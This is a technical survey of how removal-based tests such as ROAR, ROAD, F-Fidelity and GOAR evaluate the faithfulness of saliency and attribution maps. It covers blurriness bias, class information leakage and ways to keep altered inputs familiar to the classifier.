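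For each dataset and removal rate, the researchers fitted a straight line predicting the unfiltered maps' ROAR accuracies from their total variation. Total variation accounted for 83 to 96 percent of the variance in accuracy, as measured by $R^2$. Blurrier maps consistently led to lower accuracy after retraining, which is a better score under ROAR.

These fits cover only ROAR, and each uses a small number of maps. They also can't show that blurriness causes the good scores, because the more faithful methods may happen to produce smoother maps. The filtering experiments are better evidence because they compare each map with a blurred version of itself.

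### Random pixels and random rectangles

The clearest evidence of a bias comes from masks that depend on neither the classifier nor the content of the image. Song and colleagues removed either randomly scattered pixels or one randomly chosen rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining on CUB-200, in percent:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
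| 10 percent | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30 percent | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50 percent | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70 percent | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90 percent | 62.0 | 5.3 |

With half of the image removed, the rectangle and the scattered pixels differ by almost 43 points. ROAR would rank the rectangle far higher, although neither explains anything about the model.

The masks are random, so their shapes contain no information about the class. This separates the blurriness bias from class information leakage. Hiding the mask can't remove the blurriness bias, because the entire difference here comes from the information in the remaining pixels.

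Some of the gap probably comes from where the rectangles lie. A rectangle that covers half the image must be at least half as wide and half as high as the image, so it always covers the centre, where photographers tend to put the bird. Randomly scattered pixels are no more likely to fall in the centre than elsewhere. The 43 points therefore overstate the effect of compactness alone, and blurred random maps would make a cleaner comparison with the scattered pixels.

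### Why compact masks remove more

A likely explanation is that neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, though these experiments don't test this directly. On CIFAR-10, direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.89, so one neighbour alone can predict about 79 percent of a pixel's variance. Removing an isolated pixel therefore loses little information, but when a mask removes a large block, the intact pixels nearest the block's middle are far away and much less informative.

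The two random masks differ greatly in how many removed pixels have no intact neighbour. With half the pixels removed at random, the chance that all eight neighbours of a removed pixel are also missing is $0.5^8$, or about 0.4 percent. A square of 158 by 158 pixels also covers about half of a 224 by 224 image, but about 97 percent of its pixels have no intact neighbour.

Under ROAR, the retrained classifier has to learn to use the intact neighbours of removed pixels. ROAD's fill already does part of this, since it restores a lone pixel fairly well but not the middle of a large block. A fill that hides scattered removals better may therefore increase the advantage of blurry maps, even as it reduces leakage and keeps the image familiar to the classifier.

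The same mechanism could explain why filtering helped most on CUB-200. Its photographs are much larger than those of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and neighbouring pixels tend to be more alike in larger photographs, so removing scattered pixels destroys even less information.

### Could the better score be deserved?

The data processing inequality limits how much information a map contains, but a faithful map also has to rank the pixels in the right order. If a map ranks all pixels backwards, with the most important last, reversing the ranking turns the worst possible map into the best. A removal test should reward that change, even though it doesn't require the classifier and adds no information.

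Encryption is a similar case. In a blog post about the inequality, lydianottingham cites an argument by Xu and colleagues that decrypting a text makes its information usable, even though someone with unlimited computing power could have extracted it from the encrypted version. A removal test also uses a map in only one way, by sorting the pixels and cutting the list.

Cutting the list discards information, so blurring a map first can even make the mask more informative. Suppose an image is a row of five pixels and the classifier is one of two, relying mainly on either the left side or the right. The blur replaces each value in the map with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, counting positions beyond the edge as zero.

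| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left classifier, original | 3 | 3 | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| Left classifier, blurred | 2 | **3.3** | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Right classifier, original | 0 | 0 | **4** | 3 | 3 |
| Right classifier, blurred | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | **3.3** | 2 |

If the test removes only the top-ranked pixel, the original maps lead to the same mask for both classifiers. Blurring the maps makes the masks differ, so we can tell from the mask which classifier we have. The blurred map still contains no more information than the original, so the inequality holds, but it doesn't determine which of the two maps gives the more informative mask. The 2023 version of the paper wrongly concluded that an image filled according to the altered map can't contain more information about the explanation than one filled according to the original. The theorem in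 the revised version avoids this error by comparing the filled image with the complete original map.

Blurring also has a more practical benefit, which is that it can reduce noise in a map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes the maps of ordinarily trained classifiers as noisy and diffuse, and shows for a simplified network that small changes in the input can change a gradient-based map considerably. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) cites earlier work that applied Gaussian blurring to maps from a network's hidden layers to reduce noise.

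A simple calculation shows how much blurring could improve a map. Suppose the true importance is 1 for every pixel of an object and 0 for every background pixel, and the map adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A randomly chosen object pixel then ranks above a randomly chosen background pixel 76 percent of the time. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces the standard deviation of the errors to about 0.28. Away from the object's edges, the object pixel now ranks higher more than 99 percent of the time, so a better score is justified. In real maps the benefit would be smaller if neighbouring pixels have similar errors, and blurring can also erase fine details that mattered.

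Smoothing therefore doesn't have to make a map less faithful. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that more smoothing reduces "fidelity", but it defines fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map. If that map is full of noise, moving away from it may be an improvement. The smoothing in that paper is also different. SmoothGrad runs the classifier again on each noisy copy of the image, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply.

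### Separating the two explanations

Noise reduction can't explain why a random rectangle beats random pixels, since neither mask contains a signal to recover. The filtering experiments may include a similar case. Song and colleagues list ten maps, including two controls that don't depend on the classifier, a random ranking and a Sobel edge filter. Their counts cover nine maps, presumably including at least one of these controls. Each map accounts for nine comparisons, and Gaussian filtering improved all but three ROAD scores in total, so it must have improved at least six of the nine scores for that control.

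Any such improvement would be undeserved for a random ranking. The case is less clear for the Sobel filter, because blurring the edges it detects could make the mask cover whole objects, which the classifier may well rely on.

For ordinary attribution maps, removing pixels in both orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), would help show why blurring improves a score. If blurring improves the ranking, scores should improve in both orders. If it only makes the mask more compact, removal should do more damage in both orders, which would improve the MoRF score but worsen the LeRF score. ROAR removes only the top-ranked pixels, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

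The difference between the LeRF and MoRF scores offers some protection for the same reason. If we apply a Gaussian blur to a map of symmetric random noise, any pixel ranking is as likely as its reverse. The average difference is therefore zero however blurry the map is, so a blurry random map would no longer score well. The bias may not cancel exactly for real maps, because their highest- and lowest-ranked pixels lie in different kinds of regions.

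### Reporting blurriness with the score

Song and colleagues write that they want to encourage caution in using ROAR and ROAD, not discourage their use. They advise against calling one attribution method better based on ROAR results alone, and recommend reporting the score together with factors that may bias it, such as total variation. They write in the abstract of the revised *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

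A plot of accuracy against total variation shows whether a method's maps score better than others of similar blurriness. But subtracting the entire effect of blurriness from the score would be a mistake. Objects are compact, so a faithful map may be blurry, and the correction would penalise it for that.

Comparing each map with random maps of the same blurriness is a more direct test. One could compare a Grad-CAM map with random blobs of similar size, and a gradient map with scattered pixels. If Grad-CAM scores better than scattered pixels but no better than the blobs, its score may come from the compactness of its masks.

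Researchers can also remove square patches instead of single pixels, which makes all masks coarser and reduces the differences between them. The patch size can then affect the result too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the granularity of the removed areas, the fill, and the class whose confidence is measured among the choices that affect these tests.

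## What other ways are there to keep altered images familiar to the classifier?

Remove and Debias (ROAD) keeps altered images familiar to the classifier by how it fills in the removed pixels. Other removal tests can use a crude fill, such as black, and train the classifier to handle it, or remove so little that the image hardly changes. A more radical option is to shift the whole image in a direction given by the attribution map instead of removing individual pixels. The main proposals of this kind all need extra training, which ROAD avoids.

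### Training the classifier on masked inputs

The usual objection to removal tests is that a drop in accuracy may come from lost evidence or from an unfamiliar input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this objection too weak. For a single trained model, they argue, replacing some features is clearly what changed the output. Asking what the model would have answered if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

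Hase and colleagues base their own argument on what people expect from an explanation. Someone who reads that a feature was important expects to find out what the model learned to treat as evidence. But for an input unlike any in the training data, the model's output depends largely on the random starting weights and on settings the developer chose. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect one kind of information and get another.

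Their example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. The test measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder token and comparing the two outputs. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment data, so those data don't determine the model's output for it. Suppose two models, trained from different random starts, both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first gives the placeholder 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, the importance of "great" is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

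The same problem affects the scores of removal tests. The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of every training example. Each copy keeps the original label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words), so the model learns from data how to respond to masked text.

Counterfactual Training reduced accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points on average over six text datasets. To measure the benefit, Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens from texts in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The training improved accuracy on these texts by up to 22.9 points.

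Counterfactual Training also changed the scores of explanations. One simple method tries many random selections of words and keeps the best. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, this method's comprehensiveness (the drop in confidence when the selected words are removed) was 55.8 points for standard models and 31.6 after Counterfactual Training. Hase and colleagues explain that on unfamiliar inputs it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

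The remedy requires the researcher to control how the model is trained, so it can't evaluate a classifier that is already trained. Its advantage over Remove and Retrain (ROAR) is that it tests the same model that people will use. Training a model to give the right label from a twentieth of the text may also change which words it relies on.

### Fine-tuning a copy and removing less

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from a finished classifier. They train a copy of it on masked images and limit how much the test removes. With their default settings, the procedure is:

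1. Copy the classifier and continue training the copy on images with up to 10 percent of the pixels blacked out at random.
2. Select the $s$ top-ranked pixels of a test image.
3. Black out a random half of the selected pixels, but never more than 10 percent of the image.
4. Check whether the copy still predicts the right label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 50 random draws and average the loss in accuracy.
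6. Do the same for the pixels outside the selection.

For an image with $n$ pixels, step 3 removes

$$\min\left(\frac{s}{2},\; \frac{n}{10}\right)$$

pixels. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels, so the limit is 102. If $s$ is 102, each draw removes 51 pixels. If $s$ is 512, half would be 256, so the limit applies and each draw removes 102.

The limit keeps the altered images familiar because the copy was trained on images with that many missing pixels. The random masks in step 1 prevent class information leakage because they are unrelated to the class, so the copy can't learn to predict the class from them.

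Training matches testing well in how many pixels are missing, but not in where they are missing. If Grad-CAM marks a solid blob covering a tenth of the image, the test blacks out half the pixels inside the blob and none outside it. In training, the missing pixels were spread evenly, with at most about a tenth missing in any large region.

Removing even a small share of pixels can sharply lower an ordinary classifier's accuracy. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 classified 73.2 percent of intact images correctly, but only 41.8 percent after Zheng and colleagues blacked out a random 10 percent of the pixels. The fine-tuned copy stayed at 73.0 percent on such altered images, so the lost evidence can't explain the original's 31-point drop. However, the training can lower accuracy on intact images, as it did by about 3 points for a vision transformer.

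### A ranking known in advance

To check their test, Zheng and colleagues made six versions of one attribution map, replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of it with random noise. A good test should rank these versions from least to most noisy.

The table gives the rank correlation with the known order when the test removes the top-ranked pixels. The correlation is negative if the test tends to rate noisier maps higher. Partial removal also removes only a random part of the selected pixels, but the altered images are shown to the original classifier.

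| Map and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | -0.81 | -0.99 | -0.20 | 0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | -0.77 | -0.98 | -0.26 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | -0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the other tests in every row. But partial removal without any fine-tuning was also perfect in three of the five rows, so removing less seems to account for much of the improvement. For LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, F-Fidelity's correlation of 0.26 is too low to distinguish from chance with only six maps. All four tests recovered the known order perfectly when they removed pixels from the bottom of the ranking.

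ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. Leakage could cause this, because a clean Grad-CAM mask reveals more about the class than a noisy one and so helps the retrained classifier more.

Known rankings of this kind also have a weakness, because noise makes a mask more scattered as well as less faithful. A test that merely favours compact masks, a bias Song and colleagues found in ROAR, could therefore rank the six maps correctly for the wrong reason. Blurring the noise to match the original map would separate the two effects.

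F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds to evaluate two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet, while ROAR took 7,378. Fine-tuning took 2,925 of F-Fidelity's 4,026 seconds, but it is needed only once. Each further method adds about 550 seconds, or about 180 with 10 random draws instead of 50.

This approach adds the assumption that the copy still works like the original. Zheng and colleagues found that the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps looked similar, but that the copy's predictions matched the original's less often when it was trained with larger masks. Limiting the masks to 10 percent is a compromise between making the copy tolerate missing pixels and keeping it close to the original.

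### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, reduce the removal to a single patch. They divide an image into 16 patches, replace one patch at a time with a constant value, and record how far the raw score of the correct class falls. They also add up the attributions inside each patch. The result for the image is Spearman's rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and the average over all images is the in-domain single-deletion score:

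$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\text{attribution sums of image } n,\; \text{score drops of image } n\big)$$

Before the test, the classifier is fine-tuned for 30 passes through the ImageNet training images, with one random patch removed from half of them. The test images are then altered in the same way as these training images. A higher score on the test is better.

This design also rules out leakage. The test removes every patch of every image in turn, so the mask depends on neither the class nor the attribution map, and the mask information $I(C;M)$ is zero. Unlike in ROAD, the fill doesn't need to conceal the mask, because even a plainly visible hole gives no information about the class.

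Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1 to 76.9 percent on intact images and from 41.9 to 54.0 percent on images without their most important patch. The fine-tuned network remained similar to the original. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original and a VGG-16.

The rankings of attribution methods barely depended on the fill. The ranking with a constant fill correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random values and at 0.96 with the ranking for a blurred image. These rankings were much steadier than the deletion rankings of Picard and colleagues.

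It is less clear how much of this is due to fine-tuning. When Hesse and colleagues ran the same test on the original classifier, the ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the one from the fine-tuned classifier. They cite the differences as evidence that fine-tuning matters, but the high correlation also suggests that removing one patch in 16 does not distort the ranking much even without it.

Among 23 attribution methods, the best that works with any standard network was a version of Integrated Gradients, which scored only 0.25 on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad made the results worse, although SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients had been among the best methods in the ROAD experiments on CIFAR-10. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, scored 0.797. Its design suits this test particularly well because it adds up evidence from small image regions that it processes separately, so removing one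 patch mostly subtracts that patch's own contribution.

Small removals may also be a fairer test of attribution maps. With small removals, the better methods scored higher with signed attributions than with absolute values, while absolute values did better in the usual deletion test, which removes more and more patches. But when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every deletion step, signed maps from Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best in that test too. The reason may be that a map computed for the intact image describes small changes better than large ones.

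The test assumes that a region's importance is the effect of removing only that region. If a photograph shows two goldfish and either is enough for the right label, removing one patch changes little, and a map that marks both fish gets little credit. The test also uses large patches, 16 per image. With 64, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours, but the same network and altered images work for every attribution method.

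### Moving the image instead of removing pixels

Park and colleagues object to removing pixels at all. They argue that pixels are only one of many possible ways to describe an image, and that evidence spread over many pixels survives until the last of them is removed.

They demonstrate this on artificial data with 64 features. Each feature averages 1 in one class and -1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. A single feature identifies the class correctly about 97 percent of the time, so accuracy stays high until a test has removed nearly all the features, however they are ranked.

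Their alternative, Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR), treats the attribution map as a direction. It subtracts the map $v$ from the image $x$, more strongly at each step:

1. Compute $x - v$ for every image.
2. Add a little random noise and remove it again with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noisy images into realistic ones.
3. Train a new classifier on the results.
4. Count the images that the new classifier has misclassified at this or any earlier step.

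Step 2 is necessary because subtracting a map can leave a visible pattern that the new classifier could learn. When Park and colleagues skipped this step, every attribution method did worse than a random map. Step 4 counts earlier errors because a strongly shifted image can become recognisable again.

A diffusion model can also fill holes directly, as in the experiments of Blücher and colleagues, but it might restore the missing evidence, for example by putting new snow behind a husky. GOAR gives the model less freedom because it starts from a complete image with only slight noise. It may still restore some of the evidence. It may also fail to remove a pattern that varies slowly across the image, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

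### The one direct comparison with ROAD

Zheng and colleagues mention ROAD but did not test it. Hesse and colleagues compared their score with other deletion tests. Park and colleagues retrained the classifier, so they tested only ROAD's noisy linear fill, not the full method.

One test on the artificial data added increasing amounts of noise to the correct map. GOAR gave better scores to maps with less noise, while ROAR and the retrained version of ROAD scored them all the same. This is weaker evidence against ROAD than it seems, because all 64 features are equally informative, so the correct map has no meaningful ranking for a removal test to check. ROAD's interpolation also restores the values it replaces, because the average of a few neighbours is close to 1 in one class and to -1 in the other.

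They then compared six attribution methods and a random map on CIFAR-10 and two datasets of small greyscale images. Under ROAR and ROAD, the methods' curves lay close together, especially on the greyscale images, and every method did worse than the random map. GOAR separated the methods clearly and ranked the input gradient and SmoothGrad highest, though this doesn't show that its ranking is right.

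The two tests also measure different things. ROAD checks whether a map ranks pixels correctly, while GOAR checks whether moving the image against the map destroys the evidence. A gradient gives a direction in which to move the image, but a Grad-CAM or VarGrad map does not, because its values show how important a region is, not whether to make it lighter or darker. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank them. GOAR is also the most demanding of these methods, because it needs a diffusion model for each kind of data and a new classifier for each step. Cleaning up CIFAR-10 once takes three to four minutes on a consumer graphics card.

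### Why interpolation fails for text and tables

ROAD's fill does not work for tables because the order of the columns is arbitrary. Park and colleagues therefore replaced ROAD with EVAL-X, the test with random masks, in their experiments on tables.

Words have a meaningful order, but a missing word often can't be inferred from its neighbours. If "never" is removed from "never boring", the meaning is reversed, and nothing in "boring" can restore the missing word. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the average of two such lists usually doesn't correspond to any word. Interpolation is meant to keep the input familiar, but here it would create an unfamiliar one.

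Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove tokens from text. For models without Counterfactual Training, the two best were replacing the token with a placeholder and excluding the token from the network's attention layers. The second resembles patch dropping in vision transformers. The most elaborate method drew plausible replacement words from a language model and averaged the predictions, but its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best method.

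Low accuracy was taken as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, but this is doubtful when the replacements are plausible. If "sleeping" becomes "running", the sentence is still natural, but the right label may have changed. After Counterfactual Training, the differences between the four retested options almost disappeared.

Zheng and colleagues found that the problem is milder in text than in images. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, removing 10 percent of the tokens at random lowered a small recurrent network's accuracy by 2.6 points, and plain removal recovered the known order of noisy maps perfectly. They recommend simpler tests for models that tolerate missing words. But their result concerns the ranking of six versions of one map, and the scores themselves can still be distorted, as the results on BoolQ show.

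### Controlling how many words remain

ROAD removes the same percentage of pixels for every attribution method, but some newer tests for language models let the percentage of removed tokens vary between methods. They keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a token with a score of 0.8 is kept in 80 percent of random draws. This is meant to use the scores themselves, not just their order, and to avoid the abrupt changes of removing all the top-ranked words at once.

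In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) show that such tests favor attribution methods that give high scores in general. They measured how well the kept tokens preserved the output of the language model Llama on film reviews. Random scores reached 0.132 and the established method DeepLIFT reached 0.087, because the random scores kept 80 tokens on average while DeepLIFT kept 20.

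Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 1.16 of four tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 1.8 tokens, or 45 percent. The tokens' ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 percent and take the area under the resulting curve, so the result doesn't depend on any single share.

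After the correction, random scores came last on average for both language models in the test of whether the kept words preserve the output. The second test removes the highest-scoring words and measures how much the output changes. Random scores still did better on average in this test than three of the eight attribution methods for one model and two for the other. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average for both models in this second test but not in the first.

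Most methods beat random scores only when the share $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan don't settle whether the models need that much context or the methods misidentify the most important words. Their correction makes the comparison fairer, but the altered text is no more natural because the test still replaces the numbers for each removed token with zeros.
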